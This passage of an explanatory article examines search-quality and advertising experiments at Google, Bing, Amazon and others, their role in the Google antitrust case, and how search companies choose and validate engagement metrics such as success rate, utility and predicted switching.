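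It is also hard to know how much a company without a monopoly would have lost. In Bing's 47-day experiment, a worse ranking reduced the number of days on which people searched by only 0.3%, even though Bing had no monopoly and its users could easily switch to Google. The two quality scales aren't comparable, but people seem slow to leave any search engine over somewhat worse results. During a test, the affected users also still hear from everyone else that Google is good. If everyone's results got worse, Google's reputation would suffer too.

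The comparison with prices has another weakness. A company that raises its price collects more from each customer who stays, so it can profit even if a few leave. Google's worse ranking brought in less money, so Google could profit from it only by saving on costs. Mehta cites a legal article that makes this point, but he doesn't estimate the savings.

According to an exhibit in the case, research and development for a world-class search engine costs $2 billion to $4 billion a year or more. Suppose Google saved $1.5 billion a year by cutting that work, quality fell by a point each year, and each point cost $1.2 billion in annual revenue. Google would be $300 million better off in the first year and $900 million worse off in the second.

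Mehta based his finding of monopoly power mainly on Google's 89.2% share of general searches in the United States and the barriers facing new competitors. He called the direct evidence of that power limited, and the ruling does not depend on the experiment.

### A reply from the engineer who set up the experiments

Ryan Moulton, who had worked on Google's ranking algorithms for over 18 years, objected in posts on X in May 2025, which Search Engine Roundtable collected. He said he had set up the experiments and that the judge "thought these numbers were small instead of big". According to Moulton, people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse and more when they are better. He wrote that needing more searches and more time to accomplish the same thing is a cost, "and we try to count it that way".

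If Google's search team does this reliably, it should be able to recognise that a change like Bing's ranking bug is harmful. Moulton said he couldn't share the details, so outsiders can't check how well the method works. He was also speaking about the search team, whereas the pressure for more queries in 2019 came from the advertising side.

Moulton and Mehta disagree partly because they compare the same 1% loss with different things. Mehta compares it with the drop in quality, which was large. Someone who runs search experiments would naturally compare it with the results of other experiments. By that standard a loss of nearly 1% is big, since few successful changes at Bing improve a key metric by more.

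Moulton also had a statistical objection. He wrote that the ratio of the two numbers compares "two extremely noisy heterogenous things" and so understates how much quality matters. He seems to mean a well-known problem with fitting a line through noisy data. Suppose Google degraded several components by different amounts and plotted each loss of revenue against the measured drop in IS score. Random errors in the IS measurements would flatten the line:

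estimated loss per point = true loss per point × (real variation in quality ÷ total measured variation)

If each point of lost quality really reduces revenue by 2%, but half of the measured variation in quality is noise, the fitted line will show a loss of only 1% per point. This would be a serious flaw if Google calculated its figure that way. Mehta wrote that the drop in quality "correlated with" the decline in revenue, which is consistent with that method but doesn't establish that Google used it.

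Moulton can't settle the question, because Google keeps revenue figures from its search staff and he never learned how the experiments affected advertising. He did see other measures, so his statement about tasks deserves some weight, though he gave no figures and has an obvious interest in showing that ranking matters. He also called it "Kafka-esque" to use a company's efforts to improve its product as evidence that it has no incentive to do so. This is a fair complaint about motives, but a company can work hard on quality even if its customers would accept less.

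### Why revenue fell at Google but rose at Bing

Google's result looks like the opposite of what happened with Bing's ranking bug. The published results of the three large tests overlap very little.

| | Bing's ranking bug | Bing's 47-day experiment | Google's 2020 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in quality | "Very poor" results, no score | 3 points of NDCG | 1 IS point |
| Length | Not published | 47 days | About three months |
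| Searching | Distinct queries per user up over 10% | Queries per session up about 1% | Not published |
| Use of the engine | Not published | Active days down 0.3% | Fewer tasks, no figure |
| Revenue | Up over 30% per user | Not published | Down 0.66% to 0.99% |

Search revenue is the number of tasks multiplied by queries per task and revenue per query. If queries per task rose by 1% in Google's experiment, about as much as queries per session rose in Bing's longer one, and revenue per query stayed the same, the number of tasks would have to fall by 1.6% to 2.0% to produce Google's loss. So Google's users may well have searched more per task even though the company earned less.

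The most obvious difference is how bad the results were. Google's engine was probably still decent without some of its ranking components, so people had little reason to prefer the advertisements. Bing's bug may have left the advertisements as the best links on the page. Milder damage would explain why Google didn't gain 30% in revenue, but not why it lost revenue, unless people also brought it fewer tasks. Bing published no quality score for the bug, so nobody outside the company can compare the two drops in quality.

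Time could explain the change of direction, because three months is long enough for some people to start searching elsewhere. If revenue rose by 1% for two weeks and then stayed 1.3% below normal for eleven weeks, the average loss would be about 0.9%, within Google's range. Weekly revenue figures would show whether this happened, but Mehta gives only one range for the whole experiment. Nayak's warning about larger drops in quality may also be right in the long run, even though a severe drop raised Bing's revenue at first.

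Easy access to a better search engine can't explain the difference on its own. If it were the main reason, Bing should have lost more than Google, because Bing's users could switch to the market leader. Instead, Bing gained, at least while the experiment lasted.

Slightly worse results might send a few more shoppers straight to Amazon. Google would then lose some of its most valuable searches, because its revenue depends on the minority of searches that attract advertisers. Mehta cites a 2020 Bank of America study in which 58% of users looked first on Amazon when they wanted to buy something online, and 25% looked first on Google. To check whether worse results have this effect, Google would have to publish the results of its 2020 test separately for commercial and other queries.

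The test may also have made Google's advertisements less relevant, if its advertising system used any of the components that Google weakened. People would then have had less reason to click the advertisements. Mehta doesn't say whether the system used those components. The number of advertisement clicks per query would help explain the loss, because a rise would mean that people were turning to advertisements, as they did at Bing, and that the loss came from fewer searches.

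The small loss of revenue is still good evidence against the idea that worse results always increase revenue, because Google's experiment measured revenue directly and ran longer than Bing's 47-day one. But the loss was an average over a few ranking components, so other harmful changes might not reduce Google's revenue.

### The experiment in the appeal

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026, according to *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026). The experiment has barely come up in the dispute over monopoly power since then.

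Google's *Appellant-Cross-Appellee’s Initial Principal Brief* (2026), filed in May, argues that Mehta defined the market too narrowly. Google says it competes with sites such as Amazon and Expedia for the commercial queries that earn its money, and that it has no monopoly in a market that includes them. It also rejects any conclusion that it has the power "to earn more by giving consumers less". The 2020 figures would support this, since Google earned less when it gave users less, but Google doesn't mention them in its argument on monopoly power.

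The government doesn't use the experiment in its main argument on this issue either. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, defends the finding of monopoly power in general search by citing Google's market share and the barriers to entry. It adds that Google has not challenged any of Mehta's factual findings as clearly erroneous, the standard an appeals court normally applies before overturning a trial judge on the facts. His account of the experiment therefore stands for now, although the appeals court could uphold or reverse the ruling without discussing it. The two sides have jointly asked the court to give the case priority and hear oral argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

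## Advertisements that raise revenue while making search worse

Adding advertisements to the results page can also make search worse. Google lost revenue in 2020 when it weakened its organic results, but an extra advertisement earns money as soon as people click it. Any harm appears in other figures, such as fewer purchases and fewer repeat visits, and may take months to develop.

### "Defects" in Amazon's product search

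The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states are suing Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies in online retail. Sellers on Amazon bid against each other for advertising places on the product search results page. In its *Complaint* (2023), the FTC alleges that Amazon knowingly allowed irrelevant advertisements there because they were profitable.

According to the FTC, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told senior executives in late 2014 "to go big, very big" on advertisements. Two years later, he allegedly ordered the advertising team to show more advertisements by allowing more that had little or nothing to do with the search. Amazon called these "defects", and the FTC quotes Bezos as telling executives at a meeting to "[a]ccept more defects". One executive collected examples, including a Los Angeles Lakers shirt advertised in a search for "Seahawks t-shirt"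 and buck urine as the first product advertised in a search for "water bottles".

The FTC alleges that Amazon knew heavier advertising harmed shoppers. An internal study by its business development team found that it "decreases purchase rates and increases search abandonment". The FTC also cites press reports that Amazon's engineers had detected a small short-term fall in the number of customers who bought something when advertisements were prominent, but that advertising revenue far outweighed this loss in the short term. In other experiments, Amazon's overall profit rose even as the rate of defects went up. The public version of the complaint redacts both figures, so outsiders can't compare the gain with the damage.

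The FTC alleges that Amazon executives considered "guardrails" to protect shoppers, such as requiring advertisements to be relevant, but consistently rejected them. Amazon also gave its advertising team control of a tool that could set how many places on the page went to advertisements. One senior executive compared this to a fox guarding a henhouse.

Amazon did make one change that could have helped, which was to add a "cost of defect" to its advertising auction. The FTC doesn't give the formula, but an invented example shows why it would need to cover later visits as well as the current one. Suppose showing an irrelevant advertisement earns 5 cents on average and loses 3 cents in commission on purchases that shoppers would otherwise have made that day. An auction that subtracts only those 3 cents will still show the advertisement. If the advertisement also makes people slightly less likely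 to come back, and this loses Amazon another 4 cents over the following year, Amazon loses 2 cents overall each time it shows the advertisement.

In a statement that GeekWire published, Amazon disputes the claim that its leaders directed employees to accept more defects. These are still allegations, as the trial is due to begin in February 2027 under the schedule the court set in 2025. The FTC chose the quotations, many of them only a few words long, and Amazon will have the chance to put them in context.

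The reported fall in purchases counts against an innocent reading of Bezos's alleged instruction, that he accepted more irrelevant advertisements in order to show shoppers more useful ones. Better choices on the page should have led people to buy more. The reading has some basis, because any filter strict enough to stop every irrelevant advertisement will also stop some useful ones. Suppose a strict filter lets through 100 advertisements, 2 of them defects, and a looser one lets through 150, 8 of them defects. The looser filter lets through four times as many defects but also 44 more relevant advertisements, and someone who thought shoppers liked the relevant ones might reasonably choose it.

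The FTC also points out that Amazon's overall sales kept growing by more than 10% a year. It treats this growth as evidence of monopoly power, using much the same reasoning that Judge Mehta later applied to Google's 2020 test. But sales that grew by 15% might have grown by 18% with fewer advertisements, and only a long enough experiment could show whether the advertisements slowed growth.

### What other shops have measured

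Published experiments on two other platforms make the alleged trade-off believable. Moshary's *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?* describes an unnamed shopping site that removed all search advertisements for 3% of its visitors. Visitors who still saw the advertisements made fewer purchases in total, but the site made more money by showing them because advertisers paid it more than it lost in commissions.

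*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a larger test on an Android app store in Asia with about 40 million monthly users. The store normally put one advertisement above its organic results. For 66 days, over 5 million people each saw a fixed number of advertisements there, from one to six.

Revenue per user was 43% higher with six advertisements than with one. Heavier advertising also cut the number of apps people installed through search by up to 5% and their daily use of the store by up to 2.2%. Searches per user rose by up to 3%, probably because people had to look harder for what they wanted. Bing's ranking bug also raised both revenue and searches.

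The extra places were also worth much less than the first, since six times as many advertisements brought in only 1.43 times the revenue. The store's users normally install about 2.5 million apps a day from search, 50,000 of them through advertisements. If everyone saw six advertisements and installs fell by 5%, the store would lose 125,000 installs a day, more than twice as many as its advertisements normally produce.

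The store might never have learned of this from its revenue. Use of the store was still declining among people who saw four or more advertisements per search, but it would have to fall by about 30%, far more than the 2.2% fall, to cancel a 43% gain (1 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.70).

### Amazon's pop-up advertisements

Greg Linden, who used to work at Amazon, wrote on his blog that the story of Bing's ranking bug reminded him of earlier pop-up advertisements at Amazon. By his account, the pop-ups won their A/B tests and stayed on the site for months. Amazon took them down when his side could eventually show that they were hurting customers' happiness and revenue in the long term.

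Linden gives no dates or figures and doesn't explain how Amazon measured the long-term harm, so this is a recollection rather than a published result. It is useful mainly because the tests correctly found that pop-ups brought in more money during the experiment. The mistake was to assume that people would keep reacting to them the same way.

Such reversals may be less common than the stories suggest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Most thought that a change which helps a metric in the short run rarely harms the same metric later, and that the exceptions get more attention because they are more interesting. One exception they named was "hyper-monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away. They also agreed that the effects of showing more advertisements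 can keep changing for more than two months, long after most experiments end.

Pandora, a music streaming service, ran one of the few experiments long enough to follow these changes. It assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were about three times as sensitive to the number of advertisements as they would have appeared in a month-long experiment (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*).

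### How Google measured ad blindness

People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, which advertisers call ad blindness. People who see good ones may click more readily, which Google's researchers call sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google's search advertising group measured both.

Changes in users are hard to distinguish from changes in the page. Suppose one group sees two advertisements per search and another sees three. Clicks per advertisement will differ from the first day, because the third advertisement is less relevant and lower on the page. If the gap is wider after three months, users may have learned to ignore advertisements, but new advertisers or the Christmas season could also have widened it. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for these other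 influences with a statistical model.

Hohnhold and colleagues changed the design of the experiment instead. After the three months, in a stage they call the post-period, both groups see two advertisements, chosen in the same way. If the people who used to see three now click 4% less often, the difference must come from what they saw before, because both groups now have the same page. The researchers also compare the groups before the experiment starts, to check that they behave alike.

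A post-period gives no answer until the experiment is over. To follow the learning as it happens, Google adds another group that changes every day. On day 40, for example, it picks a new random set of people who have seen two advertisements on almost every earlier day, and shows them three. It compares them with the people who have seen three since day one. Both groups have the same page on day 40, so any difference in how often they click reflects the previous 39 days. (Google identifies people by browser cookies, so it calls this the "cookie cookie-day" comparison.)

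Hohnhold and colleagues used this comparison to track ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve fits this reasonably well, with the same speed of learning for all ten:

learned change after *t* days = final change × (1 − e^(−*t*/*k*))

Here *k* is a number of days that sets the speed. After *k* days, about 63% of the learning has happened.

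### From clicks to long-term revenue

Revenue per user is the product of four quantities:

revenue per user = searches per user × advertisements per search × clicks per advertisement × revenue per click

An ordinary A/B test measures the immediate effect of a change in advertising on revenue. Ad blindness then reduces clicks as users learn to ignore ads, so the long-term effect on revenue is roughly the immediate effect multiplied by the learned change in clicks. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula modelled on Google's to show how ad blindness can cancel a short-term gain.

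In this invented example, a company adds advertisements and its revenue immediately rises by 35%. Users eventually become 30% less likely to click on any given advertisement, and *k* is 60 days.

| Time since the change | Learned change in clicks per advertisement | Revenue compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +35.0% |
| Two weeks | −6.2% | +26.6% |
| Three months | −23.3% | +3.5% |
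| Eventually | −30.0% | −5.5% |

In a two-week test, this would look like one of the company's best ideas ever. Revenue would still be slightly up after three months and wouldn't fall below its old level until about day 120. But a team that had measured the learning separately could fit the curve and predict the loss well before then.

The method probably understates the harm, because it records only how people click, and someone who gives up on Google altogether has no clicks to compare. Sadeghi and colleagues say that few teams at Microsoft are willing to set up such a complicated experiment. Their alternative uses an ordinary test to estimate learning, but its estimate can mix learning with seasonal changes.

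### Why Google cut its mobile advertisements

Three months is too long to wait for every decision, so Google built a model to predict learning from things it could measure quickly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the best predictors were the relevance of the advertisements people had seen or clicked and the quality of the pages those advertisements led to. The model had very little data because each data point required a long experiment. It also worked badly for changes to page design.

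In 2011, Google changed its auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each advertisement, and gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. This is an example of a thorough "cost of defect". Google also found that smartphone users' past experience with advertisements strongly affected how they responded to later ones, and over two years it cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about 50%. Hohnhold and colleagues write that this was good for both users and the business.

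They don't publish the effect on revenue, so readers can't check the second half of that sentence, though it is at least plausible. Linden (2022) explains in *Focus on the Long-term* that a company which shows more advertisements has to use worse ones, because it has already placed the best. The average quality drops, and people stop looking at all the advertisements, including the good ones. Removing the worst half may therefore cost little and make the rest more valuable. Linden concludes that most websites show too many advertisements to maximise their long-term profits, a much broader claim than one company's experiments can establish. The app store may be an exception, unless its users took much longer than 66 days to learn.

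Google added more mobile advertisements after the cut. Search Engine Land's *The Early Impact Of Google Adding More Ads To Mobile SERPs* describes an increase that included a third text advertisement on some searches. The 2.5 screens of mobile advertisements that Nick Fox mentioned in 2019 also came after the cut. Some of those advertisements may have been better than the ones Google had removed, but nobody outside the company can check.

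### Limits on advertising space

Bing used a simpler safeguard than Google's forecast. Because Bing had a rule against raising revenue at the expense of engagement, the team made room for extra advertisement links by showing fewer advertisements. In effect, this limited the space advertisements could take up on the page. Under such a limit, an advertising team has to earn more from the space it has, most obviously by showing advertisements that people find more useful.

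A limit on advertising space is also easier to enforce than a rule against harming users, because a company can measure an advertisement's height exactly, while sessions per user changes so slowly that a test may miss real harm. Such a limit matters at Bing's scale because, according to Kohavi, experiments there quite often moved revenue by 1% in either direction unintentionally. If a team kept every accidental gain without checking its cause, advertisements could slowly fill the page.

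But limiting the space for advertisements doesn't make them more relevant. An advertisement for buck urine takes up as much space as one for a water bottle. The right amount of space also varies from search to search. In the app store experiment, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan divided 10,000 common queries into three groups by how often people installed the advertised app. Extra advertisements raised revenue substantially for queries where people often installed it. For queries where people rarely did, extra advertisements reduced installs without raising revenue, so both the store and its users lost.

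The store then used an algorithm to set the number of advertisements for each query, based on recent revenue and installs. In a 22-day trial, the algorithm showed an average of 3.1 advertisements per search. It earned about as much as a fixed rule of five, with about 3% more installs. For a brand name such as "WhatsApp", it showed more advertisements when the brand itself was advertising than when it wasn't.

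### People who searched less when advertisements moved aside

In *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, Sahni and Zhang (2020) analysed an experiment on 3.3 million people in the United States, on what Stanford GSB, the business school where both worked, describes as a widely used search engine. One group saw the usual advertisements and the other saw less prominent ones. The engine earned less from the second group, as expected, but people in that group also used it less, which suggests that advertisements do more than get in the way.

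Sahni and Zhang's results suggest that people preferred the search engine with its usual advertisements. People shown the usual advertisements used the engine more than those shown fewer, and the difference was largest among people who also used other search engines. More use can also mean more frustration, as with Bing's ranking bug and in the app store, where people searched more when advertisements crowded out the results. But frustrated people with an alternative would be the first to leave, so if the usual advertisements had made search worse, people who also used other engines should have used this one less than similar people shown fewer advertisements.

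Sahni and Zhang suggest that advertisements help people find new websites. Newer sites are more likely to advertise, and the newest tenth of sites lost 10% of their traffic when advertisements became less prominent. A ranking algorithm may have little evidence about a good site that opened last month, but the site's owner can pay for a place near the top of the results.

The experiment tested only a small change, from an average of 1 advertisement above the organic results to 0.83, so it can't show that people would welcome two or more. The type of site probably matters too. An advertisement on a web search engine can lead people to a shop that the ranking missed. Amazon already lists the products that its sellers advertise, so an advertisement there mostly moves one product up and another down.

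### When more revenue means better advertisements

The four quantities in the revenue formula help distinguish a good increase in revenue from a bad one. If the organic results and the space for advertisements stay the same and people click more advertisements, the advertisements have probably become more useful. A misleading headline can attract clicks too, so it is useful to check that people also buy more or stay longer on the pages they reach. If clicks rise after a change to the organic results, as they did with Bing's bug, the advertisements may only look better by comparison.

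A revenue increase that comes from showing more advertisements is harder to judge, because almost any company can produce one. Total purchases, including those from organic results, are a better guide than purchases through advertisements, which can rise while the total falls. Google's comparison of people who have seen the new advertisements for weeks with people who are new to them adds evidence about the following months. If the first group clicks more readily on the same page, they have learned that the advertisements are worth their time.

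Steady revenue doesn't prove that a change was harmless, either. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed many publishers' news results for 1% of users in eight European countries for two and a half months. The average number of daily users fell by 0.8%, but search advertising revenue didn't change. Google attributes this to people still using it for shopping-related searches while going elsewhere for news. The company has an interest in showing that news earns it little, since publishers want to be paid for their articles. But if the result is right, Google could make its news results much worse without losing search revenue.

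## The measures search firms adopted instead, and how they test them

Engineers usually have a week or two to decide whether a change helps. Sessions per user, which Bing adopted in place of query counts, tends to move in the right direction but rarely far enough to notice in that time. Google's semantic user needs measure can be just as slow. Search companies have therefore looked for measures that respond faster, such as how often people find what they want.

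*Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (Budylin, Drutsa and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial by engineers at Yandex, names two qualities a good measure needs. Directionality means the measure moves one way when a change helps users and the other way when one harms them. Sensitivity means an experiment can detect the movement.

### Directionality against sensitivity

Sensitive measures are often hard to interpret. Clicks are plentiful, so an experiment can detect small changes in them, but a click can mean several things. A purchase or a return visit is better evidence but much rarer. *Don't measure search with end of funnel conversions* (2026), a blog post about testing search in online shops, gives the example of a control group comparison ruined because one person happens to buy a $50,000 Rolex. It recommends judging search by clicks and reading time, and studying separately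 how these relate to sales and retention.

In a hypothetical example, a company tests 100 changes, each of which either helps or harms users. It judges each one twice, once by return visits and once by clicks.

| Measure | Right | Wrong | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Clicks | 51 | 9 | 40 |

Clicks give 46 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. The company should prefer them unless a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as a right one does good (46 ÷ 9 ≈ 5.1). With far more people in each test, return visits might detect 40 changes, while clicks detect 80 and get 12 of those wrong. Clicks would then give only 28 more right answers, and return visits would be the better choice if a wrong answer did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one did good (28 ÷ 12 ≈ 2.3). So the best measure depends partly on the size of the test.

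An experiment can fail to detect a real change. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on Microsoft's MSN.com in which page views per user rose by 0.5%. A real increase of that size would matter to a site as large as MSN.com, but the margin of error was about 5% either way, and the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more.

### Success rate and time to success

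The success rate is the share of queries that give people what they wanted, and a company wants it to rise. The simple version, used in Bing's 47-day experiment, counts a query as successful if the person clicks a result and stays on it for more than 30 seconds. The exact cut-off matters little. Dmitriev and Wu tried 15 and 60 seconds in five of Bing's measures, using over 100 past experiments. The 60-second cut-off was never better than the 30-second one, while the 15-second cut-off slightly improved two measures and made one slightly worse.

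Searches that end without a click are a bigger problem. *Bing More Effective Than Google*, a 2011 post by Xiph1980 on the technology site Slashdot, cited figures from the research firm Experian Hitwise that put Bing's success rate at 80.04% and Google's at 67.56%. Hitwise counted a search as successful if it led to a visit to a website. This method would lower an engine's score for showing the weather forecast on its own page and raise it for sending people to a useless site. The figures are therefore weak evidence of which engine was better.

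Bing uses success measures to help decide which changes to launch. Machmouchi's *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* describes pages with no clicks as one of the main cases that are hard to interpret. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) extends a success measure to include "good abandonment", when someone leaves without clicking because the answer was already on the page. Bing has to predict which people who left without clicking were satisfied, so the measure can be no better than that prediction.

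A success rate can also rise because people stop attempting difficult searches. Suppose people make 80 easy queries, of which 72 succeed, and 20 hard ones, of which 8 succeed, for a success rate of 80%. Then the results get worse, and people make the same 80 easy queries, of which 71 succeed, but only 10 hard ones, of which 3 succeed. The success rate rises to 82% (74 of 90), although both kinds of query fail more often. Counting successes per user instead of per query would show the decline.

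*What Matters in a Measure* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2024), which draws on experience at Bing, reports that scores from human raters can fall as a search engine improves, because people trust it with harder queries. A team watching only the score might undo the improvement.

Time to success measures how long people take to reach a good result, so a company wants it to fall. Bing compared two versions, both timed from the first query of a session. Time to click ends at the first click on a result, while time to long click ends at the first click that keeps the person away for at least 30 seconds. Time to long click agreed with the known outcomes of past experiments three times as often as time to click, and disagreed no more often. In the two experiments where both measures changed significantly but in opposite directions, time to long click was right.

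This measure has a flaw similar to the success rate's, because it leaves out sessions without a long click. If three people take 20, 40 and 120 seconds to reach one, the average is 60 seconds. If the third person gives up instead, the average drops to 30, and the engine appears twice as fast. A company can guard against this by also checking the number of successful sessions.

### Adding up the good and bad parts of a session

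Success is also a crude category. Someone who finds a radiator guide with the first click succeeds, and so does someone who opens two useless pages and rewords the query before finding the same guide, even though the second person had a worse experience.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Machmouchi, Awadallah and colleagues (2017) replaced this yes-or-no judgement at Bing with a measure they call utility. They treat a session as a timeline of actions and the time spent on each, and classify every action as good or bad for the user. The measure combines these into a total, which should rise when search improves. With invented weights of +3 for a long click and −1 each for a quickly abandoned click and a reworded query, the first person's session scores 3 and the second's scores 0.

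Machmouchi and colleagues tested utility against people's ratings of their satisfaction on a multi-point scale, and it matched the ratings better than success did. In live experiments on millions of users, utility was also more sensitive and more accurate than success rate. By 2017 Bing had made utility the top-level measure for the thousands of experiments it ran each year.

Utility can still fail if an action changes its meaning. A second query is a bad sign when someone is rewording the first, but not when an interesting result has made them curious about something else. Utility can also rise when a design change removes bad actions without making users happier. If Bing opened a preview of each page beside the results, people could reject a useless page without clicking on it and coming back. The score would then no longer include the −1 for that action, even if the results were just as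 poor.

### Absence time and predicted visits

Absence time is the gap between the end of one session and the start of the next. A shorter absence should mean that people were happier with their last visit. *Absence time and user engagement* (Dupret and Lalmas, 2013) proposed it as a way to evaluate rankings and tested it on a version of Yahoo! Answers, a site where people answered each other's questions.

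The evidence from web search is only moderately encouraging. Chakraborty, Radlinski and colleagues (2014) applied absence time to 21 experiments on a search engine in *On Correlation of Absence Time and Search Effectiveness*. It agreed in 14 of them with experts who had analysed a wide range of other measures. If every experiment had only two possible verdicts, random guessing would match the experts in 14 or more about 9% of the time.

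Chakraborty and colleagues also found that people tend to come back sooner after sessions with more queries and more clicks. This may simply be because some people search a lot. But bad results also produce more queries, and someone who gives up after six attempts may try again an hour later, a short gap that would count in the engine's favour. A simple average of completed gaps introduces a different error by leaving out people who never return.

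To avoid waiting for later visits, Yandex researchers trained a model to predict a person's future engagement, such as the number of sessions, from what that person had done so far. They then compared the predictions for an experiment's treatment and control groups, which Budylin and colleagues describe as virtually lengthening the experiment. The prediction should change in the same direction as the measure it predicts, and the researchers found that using it made several real experiments more sensitive.

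But keen users search more and return more often, so a model trained on their behavior may predict more future visits when a worse ranking causes extra queries. A company would need to check the predictions against experiments with known outcomes.

### Eight Yandex experiments with known outcomes

*Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction* (Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues, 2015) reports a check of this kind. The paper's measure predicts how likely a person is to switch to another search engine mid-session, so a company wants it to fall.

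Yandex could observe such switches only among people who used its browser or toolbar. The researchers collected 224,000 sessions from 88,000 of these people who had switched at least once. They trained a model on the sessions of half of the people and tested it on those of the other half. The model uses the order of actions in a session (such as a long click, or a query followed quickly by another action), the wording of the queries and the number of sessions the person has had that day. Given one session that ended in a switch and one that didn't, it could identify the one with the switch about 72% of the time. Yandex then applied the model to everyone, including people who never use a second engine.

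Four of the eight experiments improved the ranking, and two degraded it, one by swapping two random results between the second and ninth positions and the other by bringing back a year-old algorithm. The remaining two changed "vertical" results such as images, one for the better and one for the worse. Experts had labelled each change as good or bad for users. In the table below, a measure counts as right or wrong only if it changed by a statistically significant amount.

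| Measure | Right | Wrong | Undetected | Worse rankings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 of 2 |
| Predicted switching | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Share of queries with no click | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 2 |
| Time to first click | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 of 2 |

Sessions per user never moved in the wrong direction, but it detected neither of the two worse rankings. The share of queries with no click detected both, but it also showed a real improvement as harm. Time to first click performed worst, which fits Bing's finding that it is a much weaker measure than time to long click.

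Predicted switching was right in every experiment where sessions per user was right, and in three more. This is promising but not conclusive, because if the two measures were equally good, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that only predicted switching would be right in all three.

Its clean record may also be partly due to hindsight. An earlier version of the model distinguished clicks on vertical results and advertisements from other clicks, and it classified the improvement to vertical results as harmful. A page without image results can't receive clicks on them, so the model was partly measuring the page's design. Arkhipova and colleagues report both versions on the same eight experiments and prefer the one without these clicks. Their reason is good, but new experiments would be a fairer test.

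They also ran three dummy comparisons, in which both groups saw the same thing, and none of the measures showed a difference. At the 95% standard, a measure with the normal rate of false alarms would pass all three about 86% of the time, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

### Bing's archive of labelled experiments

Bing runs the same kind of check on a much larger scale. Dmitriev and Wu credit Alex Deng and Xiaolin Shi's 2016 paper on metric design, which called for "metrics for metrics", and define two such metrics. One is the share of past experiments in which a measure changed significantly, and the other is the share in which that change also agreed with the label Bing's specialists had given the experiment.

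Page loading time shows why a company needs both. It responds to many changes, because almost anything new on the page takes time to load, but it agrees poorly with the labels. The share of queries with a click on a web result did best among the simple measures Dmitriev and Wu compared. They write that Bing's own success measures did better still, but they don't disclose the definitions.

Dmitriev and Wu found that Bing's decision to launch a change was an unreliable sign that the experiment was good, because Bing runs many experiments only to learn how people behave and launches many technical changes that users never notice. The specialists' labels are slower and more expensive to produce, so Bing also keeps a random sample of recent experiments, which it can use to confirm a measure's sensitivity on more typical changes.

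Bing usually calculates the agreement score by counting right answers and ignoring wrong ones, so a measure with 40 right and 30 wrong would beat one with 35 right and none wrong. Dmitriev and Wu defend this by arguing that wrong answers usually have known causes and that the analyst will see warning signs in other measures. Ignoring wrong answers is reasonable when an experienced analyst reads the whole report, but it would be risky if software launched whichever version scored higher.

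A good measure can also be wrong by chance in a single experiment, so Bing repeats successful experiments. In one test, a satisfaction measure that very few changes improve showed a statistically significant gain, one that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. Dmitriev and colleagues report that the gain disappeared when Bing repeated the test with twice as many people.

### Clicks that never reached the server

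All of these measures depend on the company recording what people did. Bing once added code that ran whenever someone clicked a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, which normally puts people off, but the number of recorded clicks went up.

Kohavi and colleagues traced the increase to the way websites count clicks. When someone clicks a link, the page sends a small message, called a beacon, to the company's server. At the time, Chrome, Firefox and Safari often cancelled the message as soon as the person left the page, and Safari sometimes lost over half of them. The new code kept people on the results page a little longer, so more of the messages reached the server.

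Suppose each group makes 1,000 clicks, but the server receives messages for only 900 from the control group and 930 from the treatment group. Recorded clicks would be 3.3% higher in the treatment group. A success rate based on those clicks would also be higher, and the company would conclude that a slower page had improved its search results.

Comparing browsers revealed the error, because Internet Explorer kept sending click reports after people left the page. If clicks rise only in the other browsers, the company has probably improved only its counting. The same thing happened when Bing made related searches load without opening a new page. Clicks on them jumped, but the total number of searches rose by less than the clicks implied.

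Errors in filtering data can also make a good change look bad. When MSN.com lengthened the slideshow at the top of its home page from 12 slides to 16, engagement seemed to fall significantly because a bot filter had wrongly removed some people from the results for clicking through so many slides. After the team corrected the filter, the experiment showed a large increase in engagement. Dmitriev and colleagues had a warning sign, because the treatment group contained fewer people than it should have.

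### Learning from hundreds of old tests

Since 2023, researchers have worked on ways to choose a proxy using a company's whole archive of experiments, including the many unlabelled ones. Comparing a proxy with the long-term goal across the archive can give the wrong answer, because the company measures both on the same people. If the treatment group happens to contain a larger share of keen users, it will show more queries and return visits even when the change being tested did nothing.

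An invented archive shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that changes which increase queries tend to reduce return visits, with a correlation of −0.5 between the true effects. Random differences between the groups push the two measures in the same direction, with a correlation of +0.6, and have nine times the variance of the true effects. The correlation that the company sees is:

(1 × −0.5 + 9 × 0.6) ÷ (1 + 9) = +0.49

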